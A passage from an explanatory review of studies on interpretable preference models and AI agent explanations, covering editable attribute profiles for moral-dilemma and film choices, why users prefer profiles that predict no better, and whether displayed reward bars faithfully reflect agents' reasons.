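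The program averages the answers for each attribute. Suppose it says four times that a viewer loves humour, each time with a value of 2, and the viewer removes the statement once. The average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.5. After rescaling these averages, the program looks for the weights w that minimise

−Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − e‖²

The first two terms are the usual ones, which fit the weights to the person's choices and penalise large weights. The third pulls the weights towards e, the rescaled averages from the edits, and μ sets the strength of that pull.

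The program bases each statement on the option the person has just chosen. If a viewer picks the funnier and less violent of two films, the program may suggest both that they love humour and that they would rather skip action. Approving both statements adds little to what the choice already showed. Removing the statement about action is more informative, because the choice alone doesn't show whether the viewer wanted more humour, less action or both.

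### How much the names and edits improved predictions

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, picking the more ethical or understandable action. In the other, 449 people each made 20 choices about films, picking the one they would rather watch at that moment. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each choice.

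About a third of the participants made choices without seeing any statements. For them, the ten named attributes predicted 8.1 percentage points more of the choices about dilemmas than ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers did, and 6.8 points more of the choices between films. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but the researchers also tested the ten combinations that capture the most variation between options. The named attributes predicted film choices about as well as these did and dilemma choices better, so making the weights readable didn't reduce accuracy.

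The named attributes captured only about 15% of the variation between options in the 4,096 numbers. The best possible ten combinations would have captured about 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films. Most of the variation may be irrelevant to people's choices, so the attributes may explain more than 15% of those choices. But people may also choose for many reasons that the attributes don't cover. The film descriptions, for example, named the director and the leading actors, but none of the ten attributes did. If a viewer always picks films with a favourite actor who mostly makes thrillers, the program may give suspense a high weight instead.

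The other participants edited the program's statements. For each of them, the researchers compared a model that used the edits with one that used the same ten attributes but only the person's choices. People also rated on a six-point scale which of the two profiles they preferred. Each profile listed the attributes with the highest and lowest weights.

| | Accuracy gain from edits, tuned settings | Accuracy gain from edits, live settings | Preference for the edited profile |
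|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, approve or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 points | +1.1 points | +0.64 |
| Films, approve or remove | −0.7 points | +0.1 points | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 points | +0.5 points | +1.37 |

The researchers chose the "tuned" settings, including the strength of μ, after the experiment, using other participants' data. With these settings, the edits reliably improved predictions in every group except the one that approved or removed statements about films. The "live" settings, which the program used during the experiment, relied more heavily on the edits, and with them only the gain of 1.8 points was statistically reliable. A developer starting with a new kind of choice would therefore need a small trial to find good settings.

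Edits helped most when the program had data on only a few choices, and helped less as it gained more. A rental website might therefore ask new tenants to check its statements, but rely mainly on past choices for tenants who have used it for years.

Other researchers have tried to direct people's corrections to where an agent needs them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people taught a robot by physically guiding its movements. In one condition, the robot told them which part of the task it had not learned. In another, it performed the movement it had learned and left them to find the fault. Workload was generally low, and tended to be lower when people watched the robot than when they heard the explanation.

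### Preferring a profile that predicts no better

For films, approving or removing statements did not improve predictions, but people clearly preferred the profiles that used their edits. They also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate when the edited and unedited models disagreed about a new pair of films. A company that relied on a user survey would therefore conclude that the feature worked, even though testing the profiles on users' choices would show no improvement.

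The difference is even clearer with the live settings, because they produced the profiles people rated. Both film groups liked the edited profiles more than either dilemma group did, but their predictions improved least. The group with the strongest preference in the table, +1.37, improved by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

People may have preferred these profiles because they recognised their own edits. Someone who has just told the program that they love historical films will probably like a profile that includes this. The profiles might also be right about people's general taste, whereas the question was what they would watch right now. A viewer can love historical films and still want a comedy after a long day. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that people's approval of a profile can't replace testing it on new choices.

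In other experiments too, people's ratings of their confidence and satisfaction didn't reliably reflect how well they understood the agents. In the driving simulation, the reward bars helped people identify the agents' priorities but didn't make them more confident or satisfied. In Pacman, people who watched videos of important moments were about as satisfied as those who saw the bars, although they understood the agents less well. Septon and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between the explanations they tested, even though one combination clearly worked best.

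The alternative routes for the delivery robot raised people's confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But people were no less confident when the robot had the wrong priorities, even though they made more mistakes in those cases. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the model with two visible weights than in the one with eight hidden weights, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment.

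### Did the displays give the real reasons?

These experiments measured what people learned from an explanation, what they did with it and how much they liked it. None tested whether the explanation was faithful. This hardly matters for the apartment-price model, because the displayed weights were its whole calculation. It matters more for trained agents and for people, whose decisions may depend on things the display leaves out.

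*Integrating Policy Summaries* describes the reward bars as a faithful representation of the agent's decisions. As with the self-driving car, that is true of the final sum, but the researchers didn't check what the network was responding to when it calculated each bar. In Pacman, they also worked out the agents' true priorities partly from the values the bars displayed. A participant could therefore get full marks by reading the bars correctly, even if their labels were misleading.

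In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert checked explanations against a learned reward function, but without human participants. They trained a neural network on pairs of action sequences with the reward for each, and it became better at predicting the rewards for new sequences. This suggests that the pairs contain useful information about the reward function. It is unclear whether people could extract it, since the researchers generated 1,000 pairs with each method, far more than most users would study.

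In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, a language model named the attributes and judged how much of each an option had. The researchers didn't compare its list of attributes with an independent one, or change a single attribute of a film to see whether the viewer's choice changed. A viewer who chooses films for a favourite actor might even approve the explanation "You love suspense", because it fits the films they have been choosing.

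Researchers could test whether people's satisfaction with an explanation depends on its accuracy by giving some people an agent's real weights and others a believable but false list. If both groups were equally satisfied, users' approval would not be evidence that an explanation is true. People who had learned the false list well might also predict the agent's actions less accurately than people who had seen no weights.
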